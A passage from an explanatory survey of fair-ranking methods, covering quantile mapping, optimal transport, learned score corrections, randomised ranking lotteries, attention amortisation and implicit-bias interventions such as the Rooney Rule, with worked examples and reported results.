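A fixed bonus shifts a group's scores without changing their spread. Suppose qualified women's scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 and qualified men's from 0.4 to 0.8. Both groups average 0.6, but no woman passes a cut-off of 0.7, while a quarter of the men do. A bonus that corrected this would let too many women pass at lower cut-offs.

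The method of Nandy and colleagues replaces a candidate's score with the share of qualified members of the same group who score at or below it, so each score moves by a different amount. In this example, a woman with 0.65 and a man with 0.70 both get 0.75, because each scores at least as high as three quarters of the qualified people in their group. The operator learns these shares from past data that shows who was qualified, then applies them to all new candidates, qualified or not. US employment testing has used a related method that converts scores to percentiles within racial groups.

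This method produces equal opportunity at every cut-off. If 30% of qualified women score at or below some value, it converts that value to 0.30, so 30% of qualified women have a new score of 0.30 or less. The same is true of qualified men, even if a different original score converts to 0.30. For any cut-off t, a share 1 − t of each group's qualified members scores above it. The proof assumes that scores are continuous, so that ties are negligible.

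The new scores run from 0 to 1, which may not suit other systems that use them. Nandy and colleagues therefore map them back to the original scale, so that the scores of all candidates together have the same distribution as before. Everyone goes through the same increasing function in this step, so the order does not change. Finally, the operator blends the two scores:

final score = α × adjusted score + (1 − α) × original score

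At α = 0 the ranking stays as it was, and at α = 1 the adjustment applies in full.

If all six applicants are qualified and serve as their own reference data, the adjusted scores are 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78 for both the men and the women. The blend keeps the ranking AAABBB for α below 0.2, then gives AABABB up to 0.5 and ABABAB above that. At α = 1 each man ties with the woman of the same rank, and breaking each tie with a coin toss gives both groups the same average exposure. Unlike a bonus, the blend cannot overshoot equal exposure in this example.

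### Equalized odds

Equal opportunity places no condition on unqualified candidates, so one group's unqualified members could still rank far above another's and take exposure from qualified people. Equalized odds in ranking adds the condition that unqualified members have the same distribution of scores in every group.

Quantile mapping generally cannot meet both conditions. Once it has matched the qualified members, it has no freedom left to match the others. Nandy and colleagues therefore move scores at random:

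1. They divide the score range into intervals, 100 of them in their simulations.
2. For each group and each starting interval, they set the probabilities of moving to every other interval or staying put.
3. When a candidate arrives, they draw the new interval with these probabilities and pick a score within it, using the same rule for every group.

The probabilities must give qualified members of every group the same chance of being assigned to each interval, and likewise for unqualified members. These requirements are linear equations with infinitely many solutions. Some are useless, such as giving everyone a random score, so the method selects the solution that preserves the most accuracy. Minimising the average distance that scores move makes this a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Maximising the chance that a random qualified candidate outscores a random unqualified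 one instead makes it a quadratic program.

Within a group, random moves can place two people with the same original score far apart and let a weaker candidate overtake a stronger one. Quantile mapping avoids both problems. Randomness also adds no information about who is qualified, so if the ranker's scores are much less informative for one group, equalized odds makes them equally uninformative for every other group. An operator can reduce this loss by allowing the groups' probabilities to differ by a set ratio.

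### Correcting for position bias

These guarantees depend on knowing who is qualified, which operators often infer from clicks. Qualified candidates near the bottom of the old ranking were less likely to be clicked, so the clicked candidates are not a representative sample of the qualified ones. The adjustment also changes candidates' positions, which affects who gets clicked. Even if the groups have equal score distributions among candidates clicked in the old ranking, they may not among those clicked in the new one.

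Nandy and colleagues weight each click to correct for the clicks candidates lose when they appear lower in the ranking. They define w for position j as the probability that a candidate who would get a click in first place also gets one at position j, and they give each click at that position a weight of 1/w. If w is 0.5, about half of such clicks are missing from the data, so each recorded click counts twice. They prove that after quantile mapping with these weights, candidates who would get a click in first place have the same distribution of positions in every group. Each group's actual click rate is then proportional to the click rate it would have if all its members appeared first. For equalized odds, they increase the count of positive responses in the same way and reduce the count of negative ones to match.

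The proof assumes that w is the same for all candidates and searches, and that a candidate who would be ignored in first place never gets a click lower down. It also takes the users' choices as given, so if recruiters avoid qualified women even at the top of the list, the correction treats those women as unqualified and does not restore them.

The operator also has to estimate w. Comparing raw click rates across positions exaggerates position bias, because candidates lower down tend to be less relevant. Shuffling the results would solve this but give users worse lists. Nandy and colleagues instead compare neighbouring positions, reweighting the clicks to account for differences in scores between them. They then multiply the resulting ratios down the list.

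They tested the method on a simulated population of 50,000 items, about 60% of them in one group. Half of that group was qualified, compared with 40% of the other. Each search ranked 50 random items, and clicks followed the logarithmic exposure curve. They trained the method on 100,000 searches and evaluated it on another 50,000. Qualified items had very different score distributions in the two groups before the adjustment and matching ones afterwards. The equalized-odds version also matched the distributions for unqualified items. On a laptop, estimating position bias took 7 seconds, learning the quantile mapping took 9 seconds and solving for equalized odds took 100 seconds.

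With quantile mapping, the click rate rose steadily as α increased, so fairness improved accuracy instead of reducing it. This follows from how Nandy and colleagues generated the scores, though they call it surprising. Unqualified members of the favoured group averaged about 2.0, while qualified members of the other group averaged about 1.6, so removing such a large undeserved advantage was bound to help. The simulation is good evidence that fairness and accuracy can improve together when a ranker badly overrates one group, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The simulated clicks also matched the proof's assumptions exactly. LinkedIn has tried both adjustments on live traffic, where they increased invitations to less active members.

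### Moving groups towards a common distribution

Quantile mapping needs data on who was qualified, which an operator may not have or may not trust. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) describes a method that needs only scores and group membership. It moves every group's scores towards a common distribution using optimal transport, a mathematical way of turning one distribution into another, which here minimizes the total squared change in people's scores.

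The common target is the barycenter, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance from the groups' own distributions, weighted by group size. For single-number scores, it is calculated by taking the weighted average of the groups' scores at each percentile. A woman at the 75th percentile of women and a man at the 75th percentile of men both get the weighted average of their two scores. The larger group's scores change less because they have more weight in the average. Earlier work used the privileged group's distribution as the target, so only the other groups' scores changed.

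A parameter θ sets how far each person moves:

new score = (1 − θ) × original score + θ × target score

Setting θ to 0 treats the scores as accurate, a view the paper calls "what you see is what you get". Setting it to 1 treats any difference between the groups' distributions as the result of bias or error, on the view that "we're all equal". Intermediate values allow for partial bias, and the operator can choose a different θ for each group.

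For the six applicants, the targets are 0.805, 0.795 and 0.785 for both groups. The ranking stays AAABBB when θ is below one third, becomes AABABB between one third and two thirds, and becomes ABABAB above two thirds. At θ = 1, the applicants tie in pairs. Because the two groups have the same spread here, the method works like a bonus capped at 0.03.

The paper proves that, at θ = 1, the adjustment gives all groups the same score distribution with the smallest possible total squared change in scores. The adjustment also distorts the differences between members of the same group as little as possible and keeps those members in order. This optimality concerns changes in scores, not NDCG or the number of good hires, and it assumes that the original scores measure what the decision maker wants.

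Because the method ignores qualifications, full adjustment has the same weakness as the goal of equal exposure. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the best man and the best woman would both get 0.425. The method can also harm the group it was meant to help if that group scores above the barycenter in a particular setting, because moving it towards the target takes away part of its lead. The operator therefore needs to check the original scores first. Small groups and scores with little variation also cause problems, because the proofs assume smooth distributions.

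### Learned corrections

Recommendation services may have thousands of sellers and a different ranking for each user, so a single formula per group can be too coarse. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original recommender unchanged and trains a small neural network to correct the score for each combination of user and item. The network takes the recommender's numerical descriptions of the user and the item and outputs a number to add to the score. The default version has 2,113 parameters.

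Training balances fairness against accuracy. The fairness part penalises divergence between the exposure that providers, such as brands or brewers, receive and a target set by the operator. It has separate terms for differences between groups of providers and within each group, and the operator can weight each term. The accuracy part rewards a high NDCG. Sorting has no usable gradient for training, so the method replaces it with a soft version that gives each item a probability of occupying each position.

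In their experiments, Li and colleagues grouped providers by past exposure rather than by demographics. They divided them into the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%, and aimed to give each group a third of the exposure. If the method met this target exactly, an average provider in the middle group would get a third as much exposure as one in either of the other groups.

They report two measures of inequality between individual providers. The Gini index runs from 0, when all providers have equal exposure, towards 1, when a few have nearly all of it. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of exposure divided by its mean, so very large providers weigh heavily in it. With a standard recommender as the starting point, the results were:

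| Dataset | NDCG | Gini index | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 0.1000 → 0.0943 | 0.726 → 0.628 | 2.07 → 2.25 |
| Amazon Movies & TV | 0.1137 → 0.1066 | 0.773 → 0.640 | 1.97 → 1.75 |
| RateBeer | 0.4952 → 0.4284 | 0.942 → 0.847 | 4.82 → 4.76 |

The method had the highest NDCG and the lowest Gini index of all the fairness methods tested on each dataset. Li and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, but NDCG fell by about 6% on the two Amazon datasets and 13% on RateBeer. The gain in fairness depends on the measure. On Amazon Beauty, exposure became less equal by the coefficient of variation, while CPFair, which re-ranks lists, reduced this measure to 1.56 with almost the same NDCG (0.0932). Li and colleagues used the Gini index as the main fairness measure when choosing which version of their model to report, which may have improved its Gini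 results.

CPFair shifted the most exposure away from the top group of providers, but much of it went to a few providers in the middle and bottom groups, so inequality within those groups rose. The learned corrections moved less exposure between groups and spread it more evenly within them. They were also faster to apply than most of the re-ranking methods, since the service only has to add a number to each score before sorting.

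### What a score cannot take into account

Scores can produce any order for a single known list. But the operator normally fixes the scoring rule before the lists arrive, and the fairest position for a candidate can depend on who else is on the list. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that this makes some trade-offs between fairness and accuracy impossible for any scoring function to achieve, even one with perfect information about each candidate's relevance and group and about how often each kind of candidate appears.

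Their proof uses candidates who are all equally relevant and differ only in their group. A scoring function gives everyone in group A one score and everyone in group B another, so one whole group always comes first. The best order depends on the numbers in each group, as a list with one A and two Bs illustrates:

| Order | Mean exposure of A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ABB | 1.000, 0.565 | 0.435 |
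| BBA | 0.500, 0.815 | 0.315 |
| BAB | 0.631, 0.750 | 0.119 |

All three orders have the same DCG, so choosing a fairer one does not lower it. If one group has to come first, it should be the larger one, but a fixed score cannot change which group comes first from list to list. It also cannot produce BAB, which is even fairer. If each of the three candidates is equally likely to come from either group, the average gap is 0.28 with the best scoring function and 0.09 with the best order for each list.

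The proof compares a fixed score only with reversing the groups' order, so it underestimates the loss. For lists of nine, it shows that scoring has an excess gap of at least 0.05 when only fairness counts. In simulations that also allowed mixed orders, the excess was about 0.30. It shrank as the difference between the groups' relevances grew, because the order then depended more on accuracy.

Adding random noise to each candidate's score does not solve the problem if the exposure gap is measured in each list a user sees. The noise always has some chance of putting one whole group first in a list where the reverse would be fairer. A method that copied the noisy ranking but reversed those cases would do better. Singh and Joachims instead average exposure over the possible random rankings before measuring the gap. By that measure, giving all these equally relevant candidates the same random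 chance would remove the gap completely.

Fairness across many searches also differs from fairness in each one. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the highest achievable accuracy is 13.36. Removing the overall gap between groups reduces this by 12%, to 11.75, with the best fixed score, but by only 1%, to 13.21, when an optimiser orders each list. The advantage is less clear when accuracy matters most. At two such settings, the fixed score does slightly better in their results, which would be impossible if the optimiser had found the true optimum.

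Bonuses, optimal transport and learned corrections all score each item without using the rest of the list, so this limit applies to them when the goal is to balance exposure within each list. It does not apply to goals about the distribution of scores, such as equal opportunity and equalized odds as Nandy and colleagues define them.

Methods that build each list separately can do better. Singh and colleagues test a greedy method that sorts each group by relevance, then fills one position at a time with whichever group's next candidate gives the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness so far. Because this can make a poor choice early on, they also test beam search, which keeps several of the best partial lists (four worked best) and chooses the best one at the end. On simulated lists of eight, beam search came close to the best result found by checking every order. The greedy method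 also did well when accuracy had more weight than fairness. A trained model that added random noise to its scores did no better than the best fixed score.

On the COMPAS data, beam search matched or beat this trained model at nearly every setting, and on the German credit data both list-building methods clearly beat it. The greedy method did better than beam search on the credit data when fairness had most of the weight. Both methods need good estimates of relevance. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, they roughly matched the trained scores when the relevance model explained only 9% of the variation in ratings, and beat them when it explained 11%.

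## Sharing exposure across randomised or repeated rankings

No single order of the six applicants gives both groups equal exposure, but choosing at random among several orders can. Suppose a site shows them as ABABAB to half of its employers and as BABABA to the other half. In each order, the group listed first has a mean exposure of 0.629 and the other has 0.473, so both groups average 0.551 across the two orders. The average DCG is 2.636, about 0.4% below the sorted list's 2.647.

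### The linear program

Twenty candidates have more than 10^18 possible orders, so comparing every lottery directly is impractical. Singh and Joachims work instead with a matrix P, in which the entry P_ij is the probability that candidate i takes position j. For the lottery above, the matrix is:

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.82 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
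| B, 0.79 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, 0.81 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| B, 0.78 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| A, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| B, 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Each row adds up to 1 because every candidate needs a position, and each column adds up to 1 because every position needs a candidate. If u_i is the relevance of candidate i and v_j the exposure of position j, the program looks for the matrix that maximises

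expected DCG = Σ_i Σ_j u_i P_ij v_j

subject to those row and column totals and to a fairness constraint:

Σ_i Σ_j f_i P_ij v_j = 0

For equal exposure, f_i is 1 divided by the group's size, with a minus sign for group B. Here f_i is 1/3 for each man and −1/3 for each woman, so the sum is the men's average exposure minus the women's. For merit-proportional exposure, the operator also divides each f_i by the group's average relevance, which is 0.81 for the men and 0.78 for the women. The sum is then zero when both groups get the same exposure per unit of relevance. With more than two groups, the operator can add a constraint for each pair.

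The objective and constraints are all linear in P, so standard solvers find the exact optimum. The number of unknowns is the square of the number of candidates, so six candidates give 36 unknowns and a hundred give 10,000.

The site must still turn the matrix into lists it can show. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that any matrix of this kind is a weighted average of single orders. A standard procedure finds an order that uses only positive entries of the matrix, gives it a weight equal to the smallest of those entries, subtracts the weighted order from the matrix and repeats until nothing is left. This takes at most (N − 1)² + 1 orders for N candidates, or 26 for six candidates and 9,802 for a hundred. The site then draws an order with probability equal to its weight. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same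 list.

Different lotteries can have the same matrix. The table above also describes an even lottery between ABBABA and BAABAB, which has the same average exposure and DCG, but an exposure gap within each list of 0.090 instead of 0.156. The program does not distinguish between the two lotteries, so an operator who cares about individual lists has to consider this gap when choosing the decomposition.

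### Experiments and limits of the program

For the six applicants, Singh and Joachims report that the best lottery with equal exposure lowers DCG by 0.42%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031 on their natural-log scale. The even lottery between ABABAB and BABABA has the same loss. Making exposure proportional to merit lowers DCG slightly less. One lottery that achieves this proportion shows ABABAB 57% of the time and BABABA 43%.

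They also ranked 25 news articles from two sources, using readers' ratings as relevance. Sorted by relevance, the second source's articles started at position 5. The equal-exposure constraint moved its first article up to position 1 or 2, and below the top the lottery produced almost the same order every time. The sorted list already nearly met the merit-proportional goal, so that constraint had little effect on DCG. The constraint on click rates lowered DCG more than the merit-proportional constraint did, but less than equal exposure did.

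The click-rate constraint is similar to equal exposure, because it requires groups to have the same average exposure when members are weighted by relevance. In the model, an item's click rate is its exposure times its relevance, so dividing a group's average click rate by its average relevance gives this weighted average.

These two examples illustrate the program, but they show little about how much accuracy is typically lost, and both treat the relevances as known. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2021) builds the same kind of program into the ranker's training, so that the model learns relevance estimates that lead to accurate lotteries. This is in-processing, but it keeps the fairness constraint for every search. Methods that only penalise unfairness during training can let a bias towards one group in some searches cancel out the opposite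 bias in others.

Even a lottery cannot achieve merit-proportional exposure when the groups' average relevances are too far apart. Singh and Joachims point out that adding items from neither group widens the range of exposure ratios a lottery can reach. But exposure falls so slowly under the logarithmic curve that the example in which women's relevances range from 0.03 to 0.01 would need more than 10^17 extra items.

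### Carrying attention over from one ranking to the next

Equal exposure between groups can leave large gaps between individuals. In the even lottery, the strongest man and the strongest woman each have an expected exposure of 0.815, while the weakest man and the weakest woman each have 0.372. If exposure were proportional to each person's relevance, it would range only from 0.533 to 0.568. Singh and Joachims's program can aim for proportional exposure by treating each person as a group of one. Biega and colleagues aim for it without a lottery, by carrying forward the attention owed to each person from one ranking to the next.

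In each ranking, they scale the attention given to all positions so that it adds up to 1, and do the same with the candidates' relevances. Someone with 17% of the relevance in a search is owed 17% of the attention. The system records the total attention A_i that person i has received so far and the total R_i that they were owed. For the next ranking, it chooses the order that minimises

Σ_i |A_i + a_i − (R_i + r_i)|

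where a_i is the attention person i would get from the new position and r_i is their share of relevance in the new search. The operator sets a minimum NDCG for each ranking. Because each person either takes a position or does not, this is an integer program, which is generally harder to solve than a linear one. Biega and colleagues therefore re-rank only 100 candidates at a time, combining the most relevant with those owed the most attention.

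Suppose all attention goes to the first position and employers repeat the search for the six applicants. If the quality floor allows any of them to lead, the method puts the 0.82 man first, then the 0.81 man, and so on, until each has led once. The total discrepancy is then about 0.11, compared with 9.94 if the sorted order were shown all six times.

If every individual receives attention in proportion to relevance, so does every group, however the operator defines the groups. The reverse does not hold, because a group can receive its proportional share in total while a few members get nearly all of it. The individual goal also requires no group labels. But as with any goal based on relevance, errors in the ranker's scores lead to errors in how attention is shared.

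Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using review scores as relevance. They repeated one ranking 20,000 times, with all attention going to the top result. When the listings stayed in their original order, unfairness grew steadily. When the method re-ranked them with no quality floor, unfairness returned close to zero once per cycle, after every listing had had its turn at the top. In Boston a cycle took 3,944 rankings, so hosts had a long wait for their turn. Stricter quality floors left more unfairness, and in some runs it grew steadily again because no listing that was owed attention could take the top position without breaching the floor.

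The method did better when the searches varied. Alternating between seven rankings, based on ratings such as cleanliness and location, spread the deserved attention more evenly. It also produced more ties at the top, and the system could reorder tied items without losing accuracy. Balancing took longer on questions from StackExchange, where each author appeared in relatively few rankings. All of these tests used assumed values for how much attention each position gets, and none involved users.

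*What's in a Query* (2025) also balances attention across different searches when the next search is unknown. It models attention as a chance event, with a probability that depends on position, rather than as a fixed amount.

### Uncertainty about merit

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, give a different reason for using a lottery. A ranker relies on grades, reviews or past clicks, which are imperfect evidence of merit. If two products have ten reviews each and average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8, the second could easily be better, so always placing it lower is unfair.

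They start from a probability distribution over everyone's merit given the evidence. A lottery is φ-fair if, for every person and every k,

P(ranked in the top k) ≥ φ × P(among the k best by merit)

At φ = 1, someone with a 30% chance of being the best candidate must come first 30% of the time. A simple way to do this is to draw a merit for each person from the distribution and sort by the results. For lower values of φ, the operator can mix this lottery with the ordinary ranking, or solve a linear program for the most accurate lottery that still meets the fairness requirement. This program has as many unknowns as the earlier one but many more fairness constraints. Singh and colleagues consider it feasible for several hundred candidates.

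This goal can conflict sharply with equal exposure. If the relevances of the six applicants came from asking 100 employers about each, the best woman would have about a 30% chance of being more suitable than the best man, so a fair lottery would often put her above him. With enough employers, the order would become certain, and a fully fair system would always show AAABBB. The method addresses unfairness due to weak evidence but leaves the exposure gap that position bias creates between people whose merits are known.

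Sharing exposure can help a group about which the ranker has little information. In an example from the paper, a job portal recommends one person. One majority candidate is known to have a merit of 1. One of n minority candidates is slightly better, but the portal has no information about which one, and the others have no merit. A portal that maximises expected merit always picks the majority candidate. A fully fair one must pick each minority candidate with probability 1/n, which cuts expected merit to roughly 1/n. The fair portal therefore has much more to gain from learning about the minority candidates, but until it does, employers get much worse recommendations on average.

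The lottery depends on the distribution of merit, so if that distribution is biased against a group, the lottery will be too. Singh and colleagues argue that value judgements belong in this distribution. For example, an admissions officer who thinks wealth inflates test scores should state what the scores indicate about the merit of rich and poor applicants, instead of subtracting points, so that others can examine the assumption.

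They tested full fairness on MovieLens by ranking 40 films at a time using a tenth of the ratings. NDCG fell by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings they tried. They also ran a paper recommender at the 2020 KDD data-mining conference, where 213 users received the ordinary ranking and 248 the fair lottery. The lottery roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest band of exposure and reduced the Gini index from 0.330 to 0.300.

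Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations. Those with the lottery read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, but they bookmarked more papers. None of these differences was statistically significant. Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to harm users much, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial loss. The experiment also concerned individual papers, not demographic groups.

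### Fair lotteries in which every list meets group limits

A randomised ranking can be fair on average and still produce lopsided lists. Showing AAABBB half the time and BBBAAA the other half gives groups A and B equal exposure on average, but every employer sees one group ranked entirely above the other. This matters if a law or company policy sets group limits for each list.

Adding those limits to the linear program is not enough, because the program only applies them to the average. When the system decomposes the matrix, some of the resulting lists may break the limits, and sometimes no decomposition avoids this. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, solve the problem by dividing the list into blocks, such as pages of results:

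1. They solve a linear program that includes the group limits and a minimum probability of each person appearing on each page.
2. They add up each person's probabilities within a page, discarding the exact positions.
3. They decompose these totals into assignments of people to pages, all of which meet the group limits.
4. They draw one assignment and sort each page by relevance.

The third step always works if the groups are separate or nested, such as women and Black women. It does not cover groups that partly overlap, such as women and Black people.

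The guarantee for individuals covers which page someone appears on but not their position on it, so it is weaker than a guarantee of exposure. Under the logarithmic curve, the first person on a page of ten gets about 3.5 times the exposure of the last. The guarantee for accuracy also weakens as pages grow. The method retains at least 81% of the best achievable DCG with pages of two and 64% with pages of four, and the same formula gives only about 45% for pages of ten. The bound is much higher when relevances are close, rising to about 93% for pages of ten if they differ by no more than those of the six applicants.

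Actual losses were much smaller. Gorantla and colleagues tested pages of 8 to 20 items using synthetic data, image search results and chess players' ratings. Their method met every individual and group requirement and was at most 6% less accurate than the other methods. The program from Singh, Kempe and Joachims, modified to meet group limits on average, still produced lists that broke those limits when they were strict.

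### One draw instead of the average

An applicant for a single job gets only one draw. If two equally good candidates compete for one position, a coin toss gives them equal chances, but one still loses. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nobody can verify from a single decision that it was random, but they still prefer the coin toss to a fixed rule that always favours the same person. They consider choosing a student with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 to be essentially random tie-breaking, even though it is easy to defend.

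Repetition makes the objection less serious. In the lottery between ABABAB and BABABA, one group leads by 0.156 in every list, but after 100 independent draws the average gap would typically be about 0.016. Carrying attention over from one ranking to the next shrinks the gap faster because each ranking corrects for earlier ones. Neither approach helps much when a vacancy has only one recruiter, particularly if that recruiter always sees the same draw. In that case, it makes more sense to draw from lists that are each as balanced as possible, such as ABBABA and BAABAB.

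### Exposure and interaction

Equal exposure also does not guarantee equal clicks or messages. Ovaisi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness of Interaction in Ranking under Position, Selection, and Trust Bias*, aim to balance expected clicks instead. Their model combines three effects:

- Position bias follows the logarithmic exposure curve.
- Selection bias means that users cannot click on results below the point where the page or app cuts off the list.
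- Trust bias makes users judge the same result more favourably when it is higher up, because they trust the ranker.

The click rate is again exposure times relevance, but with perceived relevance in place of true relevance. With the paper's settings, an applicant with a relevance of 0.82 has a perceived relevance of 0.92 in first place, while one with a relevance of 0.77 has a perceived relevance of 0.74 in sixth place. For the ranking AAABBB, trust bias raises group A's share of expected clicks from 65% to 67%. Cutting the list to four people raises the share to 85%.

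Since the cut-off can vary between devices, the method is designed to keep every prefix of the ranking fair. It fills one position at a time, choosing the candidate who gives the list so far the best weighted sum of NDCG and fairness. Fairness means how closely each group's share of expected clicks matches its share of total relevance. With equal weight on both goals, the method produces the ranking ABBABA for the six applicants. Group A gets 56% of expected clicks over the whole list and 50% if the site shows only the first three people.

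Ovaisi and colleagues measure fairness within each user's list, because totals across users can be misleading. If one employer sees mostly women at the top and another sees mostly men, the totals may balance even if only one of the employers is hiring.

They compared their method with LinkedIn's minimum-count approach and a version of Singh and Joachims's program that treats fairness as a weighted goal, not a strict constraint. The table gives each method's fairest result for the top five recommendations, with the unfairness score first (lower is fairer) and NDCG second. The groups were popular and unpopular items:

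| Dataset | Ovaisi and colleagues | Geyik and colleagues | Singh and Joachims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.014, 0.168 | 0.040, 0.167 | 0.137, 0.181 |
| Epinion | 0.020, 0.217 | 0.036, 0.221 | 0.161, 0.212 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.013, 0.167 | 0.030, 0.169 | 0.106, 0.174 |

The new method was the fairest on all three datasets, with similar accuracy. It optimises the unfairness score, which gives it an advantage, and the program was designed to balance complete lists, not the top five. When Ovaisi and colleagues switched to a measure based on exposure, their method and LinkedIn's still did well.

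To separate the effects, they removed parts of the click model while keeping NDCG about the same. On the larger MovieLens dataset, ignoring position bias raised unfairness by 19%, ignoring trust bias raised it by 23%, and ignoring both raised it by 42%. These figures show how much the corrections matter if the click model is right. They took the strength of the trust effect from earlier research, not from users of these services, and collected no clicks on the re-ranked lists. The model also assumes that users judge members of both groups by the same standard.

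## What theory says about the cost in accuracy

None of the methods described so far could have raised the DCG of the six applicants' ranking, because the ranker's own scores served as the relevances, and sorting by those scores gives the highest DCG of any order. A fairness rule only restricts which orders are allowed, so it cannot raise the DCG above that maximum. A lottery cannot do so either, because its expected DCG is an average over the orders it draws from.

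The loss on this measure can be small even when the scores are biased. In a hiring model from *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), the employer loses less than 6% under equal selection rates when the bias factor is 0.7, where 1 means no bias. But that calculation measures quality by the biased signals, so replacing an overrated candidate with an underrated one counts as a loss.

### Recorded and true relevance

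Suppose the ranker underrates each of the three women by 0.04, so their true relevances are 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81, while the men's scores are correct. The same orders then have a different DCG depending on which relevances go into the formula:

| Order | DCG on recorded scores | DCG on true relevance |
|---|---|---|
| AAABBB | 2.647 | 2.694 |
| ABABAB | 2.643 | 2.700 |
| BABABA | 2.629 | 2.705 |

Re-ranking to ABABAB slightly improves actual accuracy, recovering about half of what was lost to the bias, even though accuracy appears to fall slightly when measured with the biased scores. BABABA is the best possible order, but it appears even less accurate by that measure.

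When the ranker underrates everyone in a group by the same amount, the two measures are related as follows:

change in true DCG = change in recorded DCG + underestimate × exposure the group gains

Moving from AAABBB to ABABAB lowers recorded DCG by 0.0042 and gives the women 0.244 more exposure in total. The move therefore raises true DCG if the ranker underrates them by more than about 0.017. If it underrates them by only 0.01, the move slightly lowers both recorded and true DCG.

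An operator who knew the exact error could add it to the scores and sort again. Correcting the ranking is harder when the operator suspects a bias but cannot measure it.

### Reserving a place for an underrated group

In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study this case through the Rooney Rule. The US National Football League adopted the rule in 2002, requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job. Critics object that a shortlist without minority candidates may contain the strongest people.

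In the model, a committee picks k finalists from n majority applicants and αn minority applicants. Everyone's true potential comes from the same power-law distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a value t is t^−(1+δ). A few people have far more potential than the rest, and a smaller δ widens the gap. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides each minority applicant's potential by a bias factor β > 1. If its top k choices are all majority applicants, the rule replaces the weakest of them with the best minority applicant.

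For two finalists and a large pool, the main theorem states that the rule raises the finalists' expected total potential if and only if φ > 1, where

φ = α^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−s) × (1 + s/(1+c))] / [s × (1+c)^(−1−s)]

with s = δ/(1+δ) and c = α × β^−(1+δ). Since φ rises with β, each combination of α and δ has a threshold that the bias must exceed, although for some combinations no bias is large enough. The formula is already accurate to around 1% with 50 majority applicants.

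With δ = 1, the thresholds are high. The last column translates them into something easier to picture, the share of jobs that minority applicants would get from a committee with that bias if it hired its single favourite each time:

| Minority share of applicants | Bias needed for the rule to help | Minority share of hires at that bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (α = 1) | 1.85 | 23% |
| 33% (α = 0.5) | 2.9 | 6% |
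| 20% or less (α ≤ 0.25) | No bias is enough | n/a |

So under these assumptions, the rule improves quality only when the committee is severely biased.

The last row follows from the extreme case in which the committee always prefers majority applicants. Without the rule, it picks the two best majority applicants. The rule replaces the second of these with the best minority applicant. With δ = 1, the second-best majority applicant is worth on average half as much as the best one, and the best minority applicant is worth √α times as much as the best one. The replacement therefore helps only if √α is above one half, which means α is above 0.25. For other values of δ, α must exceed (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ), which is 0.19 at δ = 0.5 and approaches 0.37 as δ grows.

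However, more extreme talent can make the rule harmful. At α = 0.3 and a bias of 10, the rule helps when δ is 1 but hurts when δ is 0.5, because the gaps in talent are then so wide that the bias changes fewer decisions.

The case for the rule is much stronger if potential has an upper limit. With two finalists and groups of equal size, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the rule then raises the expected quality of the finalists under any bias that keeps minority estimates strictly below that limit, given a large enough pool. The top applicants in both groups are close to the limit, so even a slight bias puts every minority applicant behind the majority's best two. The rule replaces the second of those two with the best minority applicant, who is better on average. Its benefit therefore depends heavily on how talent is distributed, which an employer rarely knows.

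They also prove that if reserving one place helps with k finalists, it helps with k + 1. This does not determine how many places to reserve. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) reports that the league raised its minimum to two in 2020.

### Minimum counts for a whole ranking

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extends the model to ranked lists and examines whether minimum counts at every prefix can recover the ranking that unbiased scores would have produced.

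Their first theorem proves that some table of minimums can always recover the true ranking, however strong the bias. The bias multiplies all of a group's scores by the same factor, so the group's members stay in the right order and only the interleaving of the groups is wrong. A table with the correct number from each group at every prefix fixes the interleaving. But the operator would need the true ranking to fill in that table, and doesn't have it.

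The second step replaces this requirement with the assumption that both groups' true values come from the same distribution. On average, every prefix of the ideal ranking then contains each group in proportion to its share of the pool. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, proportional minimums recover almost all of the lost value, and the remaining shortfall shrinks as the list gets longer.

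Suppose an employer picks 100 people from 500 men and 500 women, and bias halves the women's scores. Without a rule, all 100 places go to the top fifth of the men, whose average true value is 0.90. If at least half the places must go to women, the employer picks the top tenth of each group, and the average true value rises to 0.95.

Unlike bonus points, minimum counts do not require the employer to know the size of the bias. Celis and colleagues add that minimum counts still work when an evaluator deliberately gives one group very low scores, provided the order within the group remains correct. However, minimum counts cannot make a hostile manager hire anyone from the list.

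Bias can also compound, for instance against women from an ethnic minority. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for separate minimums for such combinations of groups.

### When one group's scores are noisier

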